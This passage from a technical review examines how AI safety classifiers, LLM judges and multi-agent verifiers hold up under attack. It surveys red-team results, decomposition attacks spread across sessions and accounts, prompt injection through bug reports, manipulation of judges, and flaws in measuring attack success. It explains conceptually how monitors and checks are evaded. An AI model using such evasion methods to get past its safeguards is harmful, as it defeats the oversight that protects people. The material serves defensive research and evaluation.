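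|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two external classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final design with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

In about 1,700 hours of attempts on the final design, no red-teamer found an attack that answered all eight questions at that level.

The savings are large and well documented, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the first version and the final design were equally vulnerable per query, there would be about a 15% chance that the final design accounted for at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across the two. The versions also protected different target models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payment rules between tests. The paid red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the version with two external classifiers,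 but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The improvement in refusals also depends on the comparison. The paper compares the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% originally reported for the first version. But the paper itself measured 0.073% for the first version, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. All these rates are far below the 15% in McKenzie and colleagues' test, so a pipeline can be much stricter in a laboratory than in a product.

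### Why does harm spread over several exchanges escape?

An exchange classifier can connect a prompt with its answer, but not with other conversations. Someone could request several harmless pieces of information in separate conversations and combine the answers into something harmful. Because each answer is acceptable by itself, even a verifier with a miss rate and FPR of zero would allow them all.

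Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, set out this argument formally. They treat a safety check as a function that has a set P of permissible texts. If a text belongs to P, the function returns it unchanged, and otherwise it returns a permissible substitute such as a refusal. A harmful text w can often be broken down as:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Here e₁ to eₙ are the pieces and S is the structure that joins them. The check can ensure that each piece belongs to P, but it can't stop the user from building w, because it has no access to the other pieces or the structure.

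Blocking the pieces would be impractical because honest users need them too. For example, most functions in a malicious program also appear in ordinary software. In the extreme case, the pieces are single letters, and a model that could not output letters would be useless.

The argument reaches its limit in this extreme case, because someone who can assemble a text letter by letter already knows what it says and gains nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must know the structure and which pieces to request, and say that the practical risk varies by case.

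More recent evidence suggests that an attacker can delegate much of this work. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a set of hard cybersecurity exercises. It solved none alone, but solved 37% to 40% when it could assign narrow subtasks to instances of the stronger GPT-5.2, none of which saw the overall goal. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue from 14 business scenarios that a similar problem can arise when a multi-agent system divides a single request.

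Glukhov and colleagues also make two arguments about checks on individual texts, the first of which concerns programs. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

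The other problem concerns encoded answers. A harmful text is just as harmful when encoded if the reader can decode it. If a check examines only the answer, without information about which codes the user can reverse, any innocent-looking answer might be an encoded harmful one, so a perfectly consistent check would have to allow everything or block everything. This conclusion assumes the target model can apply any code reliably. Glukhov and colleagues also say that it doesn't cover checks that examine the prompt as well, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Examining the prompt does not remove the problem of harmless pieces, though.

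### What can checks across sessions add?

A service can look for harm spread over several exchanges by recording exchanges and assessing related ones together. Brown and colleagues describe a real case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against 30 targets. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

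Brown and colleagues built a monitor to do this automatically. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspiciousness, and the system then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. When a request looks suspicious, or its group contains several moderately suspicious ones, a language model analyzes the related conversations together to determine whether they form a campaign. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

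The new monitor was tested on attacks hidden in simulated traffic, with ten benign conversations for every harmful one. Depending on its settings, it caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of attack campaigns, with a false positive rate of 2.35% to 3.09%. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 75.0%, with a false positive rate of 2.72%. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, which matters when later steps cause most of the damage.

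This is a useful gain, but it comes with many false alarms. At an FPR of 2.35%, a service would interrupt 23,500 of every million benign conversations. Anthropic's final classifier design flagged only about 500 of every million exchanges in real traffic, although it covers a much narrower range of harm. In a real service, far fewer than one in eleven conversations would also be harmful, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage shrank as they added more benign traffic.

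The figures also depend on what counts as catching a campaign. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught once the monitor denies any of its harmful requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) instead requires the flag to fall within a set window, so flagging too early earns no credit. It also treats harm in a single message separately from harm that emerges across many, because a monitor could detect one well and the other badly.

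Checks across sessions face a more basic limit when a service can't tell which accounts belong to the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain this limit in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* by comparing two situations. In one, three unrelated people each request one harmless piece for their own purposes. In the other, a single attacker makes the same three requests from three accounts and combines the answers elsewhere. The service receives the same requests in both, so any rule it uses will lead to the same decisions. Adding analysts would not help, since they would all be assessing those same requests.

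If honest users tend to request such pieces from established accounts, a service can still be stricter with new accounts without refusing many honest users. Sun and colleagues show that this works against an attacker who follows a fixed plan, but not against one who can retry and learn from refusals. None of the ten defences they tested stopped the attacks while keeping refusals of benign requests acceptably low. In their view, an effective defence needs evidence or controls from outside the conversation, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

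### What changes when developers restrict an agent's actions?

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat harmful output as a security problem and borrow established methods such as access control. Access control limits what an untrusted source can affect, whatever text that source produces, so it doesn't require a correct verdict on every text.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to prompt injection by dividing an AI agent in two. The Explore Agent reads untrusted material, such as a bug report from a stranger, but cannot carry out actions with real consequences. The Safe Agent can carry out those actions but never sees the untrusted material. The Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent only short hints, of at most 100 characters in most of the experiments, and a detector checks each hint for injected instructions. The design relies on the observation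 that successful injections against the newest models tend to be long.

The Twin Agent evaluation used 232 software bugs, with malicious instructions hidden in the bug reports. An ordinary agent running on GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs, but standard attacks had a success rate of 97.0% against it. Twin Agent fixed 62.5%, with an attack success rate of 0%. A version with no communication between the agents also had an attack success rate of 0%, but it fixed none of the bugs. Longer hints made the system more useful and easier to attack.

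The design does not address malicious users, because the Safe Agent trusts the user's instructions in most of these applications. It also cannot recognise when someone combines harmless answers to cause harm. It does make prompt injection harder by reducing how much untrusted text can influence an action.

Hu and colleagues then attacked the system with knowledge of its design, testing each agent alone before testing the whole.

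| What they attacked | What counted as success | Length of test | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Agent | It chose the harmful action | One turn | 0% |
| Explore Agent | It passed on the attacker's message | One turn | 100% |
| Whole system | It carried out the harmful action | Full task | 4.7% |

The three component scores measure different things, so multiplying them would wrongly predict an ASR of 0% for the whole system. Looking only at the Explore Agent would also be misleading, because it might make the design seem worthless.

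The 100% means only that the attacker could control what the Explore Agent sent. The design allows for this by giving the Explore Agent little power. The 0% describes the Safe Agent's next response to a single hint. In a full task, the Safe Agent works through many turns, so malicious hints can reach it repeatedly and at different stages. The 0% also came from only 20 optimised messages. If Hu and colleagues tried each message once, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 14%.

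The full runs explain the 4.7% better than the separate tests do. At least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 runs (24.6%), and the Safe Agent then carried out the harmful action in 11 of those 57 (19.3%). Multiplying these two rates does give 4.7%, because the second was measured only on runs in which the detector had already failed. Predicting the ASR of a multi-agent safety verifier from its parts likewise requires knowing how often each component fails on inputs that have already caused the others to fail.

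When Hu and colleagues repeated the 11 successful attacks five times each, none of the 55 repeats worked. They conclude that the successes were largely due to chance, and suggest running the agent several times and taking a vote. But an attacker who can keep submitting bug reports also gets more chances to succeed. Hu and colleagues optimised their attack on single turns because searching over full tasks would have cost too much, so a search aimed at the whole system might do better.

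## Can the final judge or the agents' discussion be the weakest part?

Twin Agent keeps attacker-written text away from the agent that has the power to act. In most multi-agent safety verifiers, by contrast, the judge that makes the final decision usually reads the prompt, the answer or the analysts' accounts of them. An attacker who misleads the judge doesn't need to mislead the analysts. If the analysts discuss the exchange first, one analyst's mistake can also spread to another.

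### How much can one judge undo?

Suppose two analysts assess an exchange and a judge then decides. Let q be the probability that neither analyst flags an unsafe exchange, and o the probability that the judge overrules a correct warning. If the judge never blocks an exchange that both analysts passed, the verifier's miss rate is:

q + (1 − q) × o

In the earlier example, two independent analysts each missed 20% of unsafe exchanges, and both missed the same 4%. A judge that overrules 10% of correct warnings raises the verifier's miss rate from 4% to 13.6%. If it overrules one correct warning in six, the miss rate reaches 20%, and the verifier is no better than one analyst. If the analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the miss rate reaches 20% when the judge overrules about one correct warning in eight.

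The judge is useful because it clears false alarms. Between them, the two analysts in the example wrongly flag 19% of legitimate requests. A judge that clears 70% of those flags lowers the false positive rate (FPR) to 5.7%.

Thota and colleagues' static results suggest that letting a judge overrule warnings can be a good trade-off. If the Judge alone accounts for the differences between their full design and the block-if-any rule, it cleared 72% of the false alarms and overruled only 2.4% of the correct warnings. Their attack aimed at the Judge did little better than their general one. But a persistent attacker would look for the kind of justification that most often makes the judge overrule warnings, and a test-set average doesn't show how often that kind would work.

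### Would a fixed rule be safer?

A fixed rule, such as block-if-any, receives only the analysts' verdicts, so no wording in the prompt can change how it combines them. A developer can also check every combination of verdicts in advance. The attacker can still mislead the analysts but has no further component to attack.

The drawback of a fixed rule is that its output doesn't depend on why an analyst objected, so the phishing lesson's teaching purpose could not count as an explanation.

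It is unclear how well judges use such context. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges by giving them new information and different definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they were generally unlikely to change their evaluations when the context or definition conflicted with the safety standard they already applied. A judge this rigid has less of an advantage over a fixed rule. It might also be harder to mislead with a false explanation, but that would need a separate test.

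A compromise is to show the judge only structured verdicts, such as a label from a fixed list, and withhold the prompt, the answer and the analysts' written reasoning. This keeps the attacker's text out of the judge's input, but it removes most of the reason for using a language model as the judge. If two analysts each choose one of four labels, the judge can receive only 16 different inputs. The developer could write down the right decision for each, which would cost less to run and give the same result every time.

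Some context can still reach such a table through the labels. For example, the intent analyst might have a label for requests with a teaching purpose and no intended victim. But that analyst reads the prompt, so an attacker would then aim a false explanation at the analyst instead of the judge.

An analyst's written reasons give the judge more context, but they also give the attacker a way to influence the judge, because an analyst that quotes or summarises the exchange may repeat the attacker's wording. The hints in Twin Agent involved a similar trade-off. None of the studies described so far compares a judge that reads free text, a judge that sees only structured verdicts, and a fixed rule under the same adaptive attack, so the choice between them still rests mostly on reasoning rather than experimental evidence.

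### How do single judges fare under manipulation?

Small, fixed changes to an answer can defeat a judge that is very accurate on ordinary test data. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 human-labelled exchanges, half of them unsafe. The judges were WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and one built for HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote the answers in different styles that weren't meant to mislead anyone. New human labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time. In another experiment, Eiras and colleagues altered the answers in three ways meant to mislead a judge, but left the harmful content in place. The table gives each judge's miss rate.

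| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten as a story | Worst of the three alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |

With only 50 unsafe answers, each one counts for two percentage points, so the small differences mean little. WildGuard's drop is too large to explain this way. It was the most accurate of the four on the original answers, at 93%, but two alterations made it label all 100 exchanges safe. The HarmBench judge appears more robust in the table, but a stronger version of one alteration raised its miss rate to 94%.

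Eiras and colleagues used the same alterations on every judge, so an attack fitted to a particular judge might do better. However, they edited the answers directly, while an ordinary user would first have to get the target model to write an answer in the altered form. Eiras and colleagues consider this feasible for at least some models but did not demonstrate it.

In the same data, the miss rate depends on how the four judges' verdicts are combined. Under each alteration, at least one judge missed no more than 12% of the unsafe answers, so a rule that blocks an answer if any judge flags it would also have missed at most 12%. That rule's FPR on the original answers would have been at least 22%, the HarmBench judge's own rate. A final judge that failed as WildGuard did would have let every harmful answer through, whatever the other judges reported.

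The four judges are trained classifiers, while the final judge in most published verifiers is a general-purpose model with written instructions, which may be more vulnerable to attack. The simplest alteration hardly affected the four classifiers, but Eiras and colleagues report that it worked against a more general judge model with 8 billion parameters.

### What did RobustJudge find?

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models with the RobustJudge framework, which covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. The judges grade the quality of work such as translations, summaries and code, not its safety. The attacker can change only the text submitted for grading.

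The strongest attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.55% when the judge scored one answer at a time. Li and colleagues count any rise in the score that a real improvement in quality doesn't explain, so this rate would be less serious for a verifier than it sounds. GPT-5 had an average ASR of 82.82% across seven attacks, but the average unexplained rise was only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. In a verifier, such a rise would matter only if it moved the exchange across the blocking threshold. When the judge had to choose between a flawed answer and a good one, the strongest attack succeeded 51.06% of the time.

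Neither reasoning ability nor special training as a judge consistently protected judges from attack. The judge's instructions could greatly change how often an attack succeeded. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the same attack succeeded 6.67% of the time with one widely used set of instructions and 73.33% of the time with another. An operator who rewrites a final judge's instructions therefore can't assume that earlier test results still hold.

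Three of the defences added reminders or markers to the judge's prompt, but over 60% of attacks still succeeded against each. Splitting the text into different units before the judge read it reduced the attack success rate to 16.79%, but the judge retained only 29.67% of its normal performance. A separate language model that looked for manipulation offered the best balance. With it, 27.33% of attacks succeeded, but it also rejected a third of the legitimate texts.

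The defences may be even weaker than these figures suggest. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who knows the deployed defence and optimises the attack to get past it. Some of their attacks used feedback from a judge, but that is a weaker test than optimising the attack against the judge and its defence together.

In a case study, Li and colleagues found that existing attacks barely changed the score that PAI-Judge, a commercial grading service from Alibaba Cloud, gave a flawed answer. An attack they then developed for that service raised the overall score to about 8 out of 10 without correcting the flaws. This single example doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

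There is still little research on the security of judges. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 works selected from 863 and finds that earlier surveys of language-model judges mostly treated security in passing. It separates studies that attack judges from studies that use judges as a defence. Both kinds of study apply to a verifier's final judge, because relying on it as a defence gives attackers a reason to target it. The review probably leaves out some recent work, because it included a preprint only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations.

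### Do committees of different models resist manipulation?

Replacing the single judge with a vote among different models is an obvious remedy, and the reported results are encouraging. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested attacks on individual judges and on committees of three, five and seven models. As in RobustJudge, the judges assessed quality, not safety. An attack counted as successful if it changed the score by at least two points or reversed a verdict.

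Their strongest attack was a search that used a judge's feedback to improve the text. The table gives its results, with 95% confidence intervals from a later thesis, Maloyan (2026), *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*.

| Judge | ASR |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, the weakest single judge | 73.8% ± 6.1 |
| Claude-3-Opus, the strongest single judge | 42.9% ± 6.9 |
| Committee of three | 39.4% ± 6.8 |
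| Committee of five | 26.8% ± 6.1 |
| Committee of seven | 19.3% ± 5.5 |

The thesis reuses the committee results from the 2025 paper, so it is not a replication. Its main contribution here is wider intervals. The paper reported 19.3% ± 2.5 for seven models, which is too narrow an interval for about 200 trials. The corrected intervals for five and seven models overlap.

Maloyan describes the improvement as a reduction of 47 to 55 percentage points, which is correct relative to Gemma-3-4B. But an operator who could afford a committee could also afford the strongest single judge, Claude-3-Opus. Compared with that model alone, the reduction is 24 points for a committee of seven and 16 for a committee of five, and a committee of three was barely better.

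Maloyan and Namiot do not report refitting the attack to the committee, and judging by their results, this seems to matter. Suppose the committee consisted of the five models they tested individually, and the attack misled each one independently at its individual rate. The attack would then mislead a majority about 66% of the time, rather than the 26.8% they report. Voting alone can't explain such a large improvement, because the attack misled three of the five models more often than not.

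One likely explanation is that text fitted to one judge often fails on another. When Maloyan and Namiot transferred attacks from open-weight judges to GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus, the strongest attack succeeded 35.2% of the time. A committee benefits from this as long as the attacker prepares against a single model. An attacker who could see the committee's verdicts and keep only text that swayed most of its members would overcome much of that disadvantage. Maloyan and Namiot list how well defences work against adaptive attackers as an open question.

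The voting rule may account for another part of the improvement. The committees needed at least 60% agreement to reach a decision, so five of seven members had to agree, rather than the four needed for a simple majority. If a split committee counted as a failed attack, the threshold by itself lowered the ASR. A safety verifier would get the same benefit only if it blocked every exchange on which its members failed to agree, which would also block some legitimate users' exchanges.

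The membership of the largest committee is also unclear. The main text names only five judge models, so the committee of seven must have included others or used some more than once.

### Does discussion correct errors or spread them?

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that discussion helps. Its benchmark, HAJailBench, contains 11,100 responses from 11 target-model configurations to 100 harmful goals. Each goal was presented either plainly or through one of 11 jailbreak methods. People rated every response for safety, and two more annotators reviewed the cases where the first human rating differed most from the ratings of two reference models.

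Lin and colleagues' own system resembles CourtGuard, except that the two sides argue over five aspects of safety chosen to suit the exchange, rather than over retrieved policy excerpts. They measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The table shows the results with Qwen3-14B in every role. The costs are estimates at mid-2025 prices.

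| Rounds of debate | Kappa | Cost per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $0.12 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $0.29 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $0.36 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $0.41 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $0.44 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $0.47 |

The first round brought about three quarters of the improvement. After the third, agreement fell slightly. Lin and colleagues attribute this to noise and accumulating errors, but they report no margin of error for the drop. Discussion brought the small model close to, but still below, the larger GPT-4o, which reached 0.759 on its own at roughly twice the cost of the three-round debate.

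Discussion improves accuracy only if agents change their verdicts for good reasons. In the RADAR example, the auditor withdrew a mistaken "safe" verdict after the critic objected. The same readiness to give way would let a mistaken critic persuade an auditor to withdraw a correct warning. Lin and colleagues' debate can also end early, as soon as the critic and the defender agree on the level of risk. This saves computing power, but if the critic has wrongly conceded, the debate ends before another objection could correct the mistake.

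Agents can also conform without any argument. The title of Hu and Qu's *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* indicates that secret voting is not enough if all the voters have read the same misleading text.

Agents also tend to trust what other agents pass on. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models that rejected a malicious instruction carried it out when it came from another agent. The paper's own experiment used a general-task pipeline of ten agents, including a reviewer, a critic and a validator that were supposed to catch mistakes. After a successful attack, the pipeline recovered in at most 22% of cases, and in under 10% for two of the four types of attack.

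The recovery figures are more useful than the paper's success rates, which contradict its ranking of the attacks. The paper calls prompt injection the most effective, at 61% to 72%, but reports 76% to 86% for the other three. Some of the attacks also required the attacker to forge messages from the pipeline's own agents. A chatbot user normally can't do that to a verifier, and would have to get an analyst to repeat the misleading text in its assessment. Even so, Bappy and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a final reviewer will correct an error that earlier agents have accepted.

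Debate can also amplify harmful content when its purpose is to answer the user, as Qi, Zou and colleagues (2025) found in *Amplified Vulnerabilities*.

A verifier can keep some protection against conformity by recording each analyst's verdict before the discussion starts. Thota and colleagues' Judge reads both rounds, so it can detect when an analyst has withdrawn a warning. A developer could also add a fixed rule that sends any withdrawn warning about serious harm for human review. This rule would bring back some of the false alarms that the discussion was meant to remove, but nothing the agents said could override it.

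### Why is accuracy on collected attacks not enough?

The jailbreaks in HAJailBench were attempts to get harmful answers out of target models, and none had to get past Lin and colleagues' judge. The kappa of 0.733 therefore measures how well the judge recognises harmful answers when nobody is trying to mislead it.

On JailJudge-ID, a second set of jailbreaks, the debate system reached a kappa of 0.684, compared with 0.601 for an earlier multi-agent judge. This is good evidence that the improvement isn't specific to HAJailBench, but it covers only attacks that other people had already collected for other purposes.

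A judge's performance can differ sharply between datasets even when no one attacks it. Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 92 of the 100 exchanges that Eiras and colleagues used (a kappa of 0.84). On HAJailBench, its kappa was −0.006, no better than chance, although both datasets draw on an earlier benchmark, JailbreakBench. Differences in how the two groups ran the classifier may explain part of the gap.

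Choosing a judge by its accuracy on collected exchanges can even lead to the wrong choice. In *Know Thy Judge*, WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges by that measure, but it was also the only one that the alterations defeated completely.

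## How do we know whether an attack succeeded?

Safety judges like those Eiras and colleagues tested can also serve as scoring judges, and their mistakes then distort a verifier's measured attack success rate (ASR). The verifier looks weaker than it is if the scoring judge counts harmless answers as successes, and stronger than it is if the judge misses harmful answers that got past the verifier.

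### How do a judge's mistakes change the ASR?

Suppose the true ASR is a. Let r be the judge's recall, which is the share of real successes that it recognises, and let f be the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured ASR will be:

r × a + f × (1 − a)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to two hypothetical systems. Attacks succeed half the time against each, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet the measured ASR is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each. On the first, it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, the figures are 90% and 30%.

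Counting failed attacks as successes distorts the measured ASR most when few attacks really succeed. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks but also counts 5% of failed ones as successes. For an undefended model with a true ASR of 80%, the measured ASR would be 73%, which is fairly close. For a verifier that lowers the true ASR to 2%, the measured ASR would be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

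### How can researchers correct a measured ASR?

The usual correction multiplies the attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, the share of attacks it labels successful that really succeeded. Suppose a judge labels 400 of 1,000 attacks successful, an ASR of 40%. People then check a random sample of the 400 and find that 60% of the sample is really harmful. The corrected ASR is 0.40 × 0.60 = 24%.

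This figure leaves out successes that the judge missed. To estimate those, people also have to check a sample of the 600 attacks that the judge counted as failures. If 5% of those 600 attacks produced harmful answers, that adds 30 successes and raises the ASR to 27%.

Evaluators can't safely reuse a judge's precision from one test in another. The judge in the earlier example has a precision of 99% on the undefended model but only 27% with the verifier in place, even though its recall and the rate at which it mislabels failed attacks are the same. Evaluators therefore need new human labels for each defence.

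*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) has data showing how much missed harm matters. Gao ran four judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled, about 45% of them harmful. If each answer were one attack attempt, these figures would imply the following results.

| Scoring judge | Precision | Recall | Measured ASR | After precision correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
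| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which rarely misses harm. It barely helps with the two Qwen models, which miss most harmful answers despite their high precision. An evaluator who relied on Qwen2.5-3B would conclude that a defence had stopped nearly every attack.

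The three general-purpose models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a current frontier model might do much better. The comparison also favours the HarmBench classifier, because the 596 answers come from the dataset its developers used to validate it.

### What happens when only the judge changes?

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source program that runs collections of attacks against a model and reports an attack success rate (ASR) for each category. Most of Garak's built-in judges are simple rules, such as searching for phrases that usually indicate a refusal. Erez and colleagues rescored the models' existing answers with Grok-4.1.

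Garak's built-in judges and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 attack categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in the worst. To find out which was more accurate, Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a reference. Across the 22 categories, the built-in judges matched the reference 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched it 89% of the time, although the built-in judges did better in four categories. A majority vote of three language models matched it 88% of the time, no better than Grok-4.1 alone.

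The reference was itself a language model. In a check of 200 answers, it agreed 93% of the time with a single human annotator, the paper's first author. This agreement supports the large gap between 72% and 89% but is weak evidence for small differences.

Erez and colleagues also report that the choice of judge can change the attack success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This figure is an upper bound, derived from how often Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed. The actual change is smaller when mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

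Some disagreements between judges don't affect the attack success rate (ASR). In the pilot study *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 score the same 112 replies from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Pairs of judges gave the same score only 41% to 60% of the time, but they mostly disagreed about whether a refusal was firm or soft, and neither counts as a successful attack. All three judges agreed on each of the four successes.

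The pilot included only 15 conversations and compared the judges with each other, so it can't show how often they were all wrong together. The three judge models were also the targets. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues checked whether models scored their own replies differently, but had too little data to tell.

### How accurate are judges on the outputs of attacks?

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that developers validate judges on the wrong material, because attack evaluations can differ from the validation data in three ways. Attacks can produce garbled or unusual text (attack shift), each target model has its own style (model shift), and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others (data shift).

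To measure the effects, the researchers ran five attack methods against four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. They kept the answers that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had scored as harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. They labelled 2,370 themselves and hired annotators for the other 4,272. They then reviewed 90 of the annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

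People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (22%) harmful, so StrongREJECT was wrong about most of this sample. The paper reports this share as 78%, but 22% matches both the counts and the paper's statement that low harm ratings were the most common.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

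The effects of attack shift and model shift depended on each other. When the attacker sent the harmful requests unaltered, the HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Averaged over all attacks, smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge. Data shift also affected accuracy, which varied considerably between categories of harm and between individual requests.

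Making the judges stricter or more lenient would not have solved the problem. Schwinn and colleagues measured how often a judge scored a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give a rate of 50%. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the judge JailJudge had a rate between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

Adding judges did not help much either. For several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Their average scores did not clearly match the human ratings.

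However, the "coin flip" result applies to difficult cases. StrongREJECT had already wrongly rated every harmless answer in the test as harmful, and the test left out the easy refusals that make up most attack outputs. This probably explains much of the difference from Gao's test, in which the HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate. The selection also means that Schwinn and colleagues could not measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT had missed.

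Their labels also measure whether the target model complied, regardless of whether its answer would work. An answer with useless instructions could still be labeled harmful, so even an attack that people have confirmed as successful may pose little danger.

### Can an attack succeed only against the judge?

If the judge that guides an iterative attack is flawed, the search can find the judge's mistakes instead of finding harmful answers.

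A judge's mistakes can make an attack look successful even if the attack wasn't designed to mislead the judge. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks that Schwinn and colleagues tested, tries many small variations of a prompt and keeps the answer that looks most harmful. Their experiments allowed up to 10,000 tries per request. Suppose the target model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Over 10,000 independent tries, the judge would flag about ten answers, and the attack would almost certainly count as a success.

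In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before correction and the lowest after they multiplied each result by the judge's precision. They also found that answers did not become consistently more harmful as attacks progressed. This may be partly because they had already removed answers that StrongREJECT scored as harmless, including most refusals.

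If a search stops at the first answer the judge flags, it may stop at a harmless answer that the verifier correctly allowed. The evaluation then counts that answer as a verifier failure, and the search ends before it can find a real one.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If the judge's precision is 60% and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one flagged answer is really harmful rises from 60% with one answer to 94% with three. The gain is smaller if all three answers exploit the same flaw in the judge. When the judge has flagged several answers to the same request, multiplying the attack success rate by precision can overcorrect, because only one of those answers has to be harmful for the attack to succeed.

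Schwinn and colleagues also released two datasets. One of them, ReliableBench, contains the 41 requests that judges scored most accurately, with an average accuracy of 70%. The paper gives the average for all 100 requests as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Because the 41 requests were chosen for high judge accuracy, judges might be somewhat less accurate on new answers to them. Using only these requests would also leave out the kinds of harm that judges find hardest to recognise.

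JudgeStressTest contains 971 answers that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly. It is useful for finding a judge's weaknesses before an evaluation starts, but a judge's accuracy on it would be a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary outputs.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes a scoring method that replaces one open-ended judgement with several simpler tasks. The method prioritises avoiding false successes, even if it misses some real ones. This is sensible when testing a claim that a new attack works, but in a test of a verifier, the missed successes would make the defence look more robust than it is.

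### What if the scoring judge and the verifier share a model?

Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks produce a harmful answer that the verifier allows, so the true ASR is 10%. A scoring judge that misses 20% of harmful answers, independently of the verifier, would give a measured ASR of 8%. A judge running on the verifier's model might do much worse on these 100 answers, because that model has already misjudged all of them. If it missed 80, the measured ASR would be 2%.

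In the extreme case, a scoring judge that always agreed with the verifier would give an ASR of 0%, however bad the verifier was, because it would approve everything the verifier approved. Giving the judge and verifier the same instructions can have a similar effect even when they are different models, because the score will miss any type of harm the instructions omit.

The simplest precaution is to use a scoring judge from a different model family from the verifier's, with separately written instructions. If the verifier is based on Gemini, as Thota and colleagues' is, the scoring judge should not be a Gemini model. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes.

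Human labels provide a more independent check, especially if the annotators don't know which defence was in use or the automated judge's verdict. They should label both answers the judge counted as successes and answers it didn't. Annotators also make mistakes. When two annotators independently labelled 80 harmful answers that Gao had reframed to mislead automated judges, they disagreed on five, and in two of those cases the framing had misled one of them.

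Evaluators can also score the final answers with a different judge from the one whose feedback the attacker used during the search. In an experiment on Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues found that using a separate judge lowered the attack success rate only modestly. But both judges were trained in the same way on similar data, so they probably shared many weaknesses. The result doesn't show that a more independent judge would also make little difference.

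### How can evaluators tell what an AI agent actually did?

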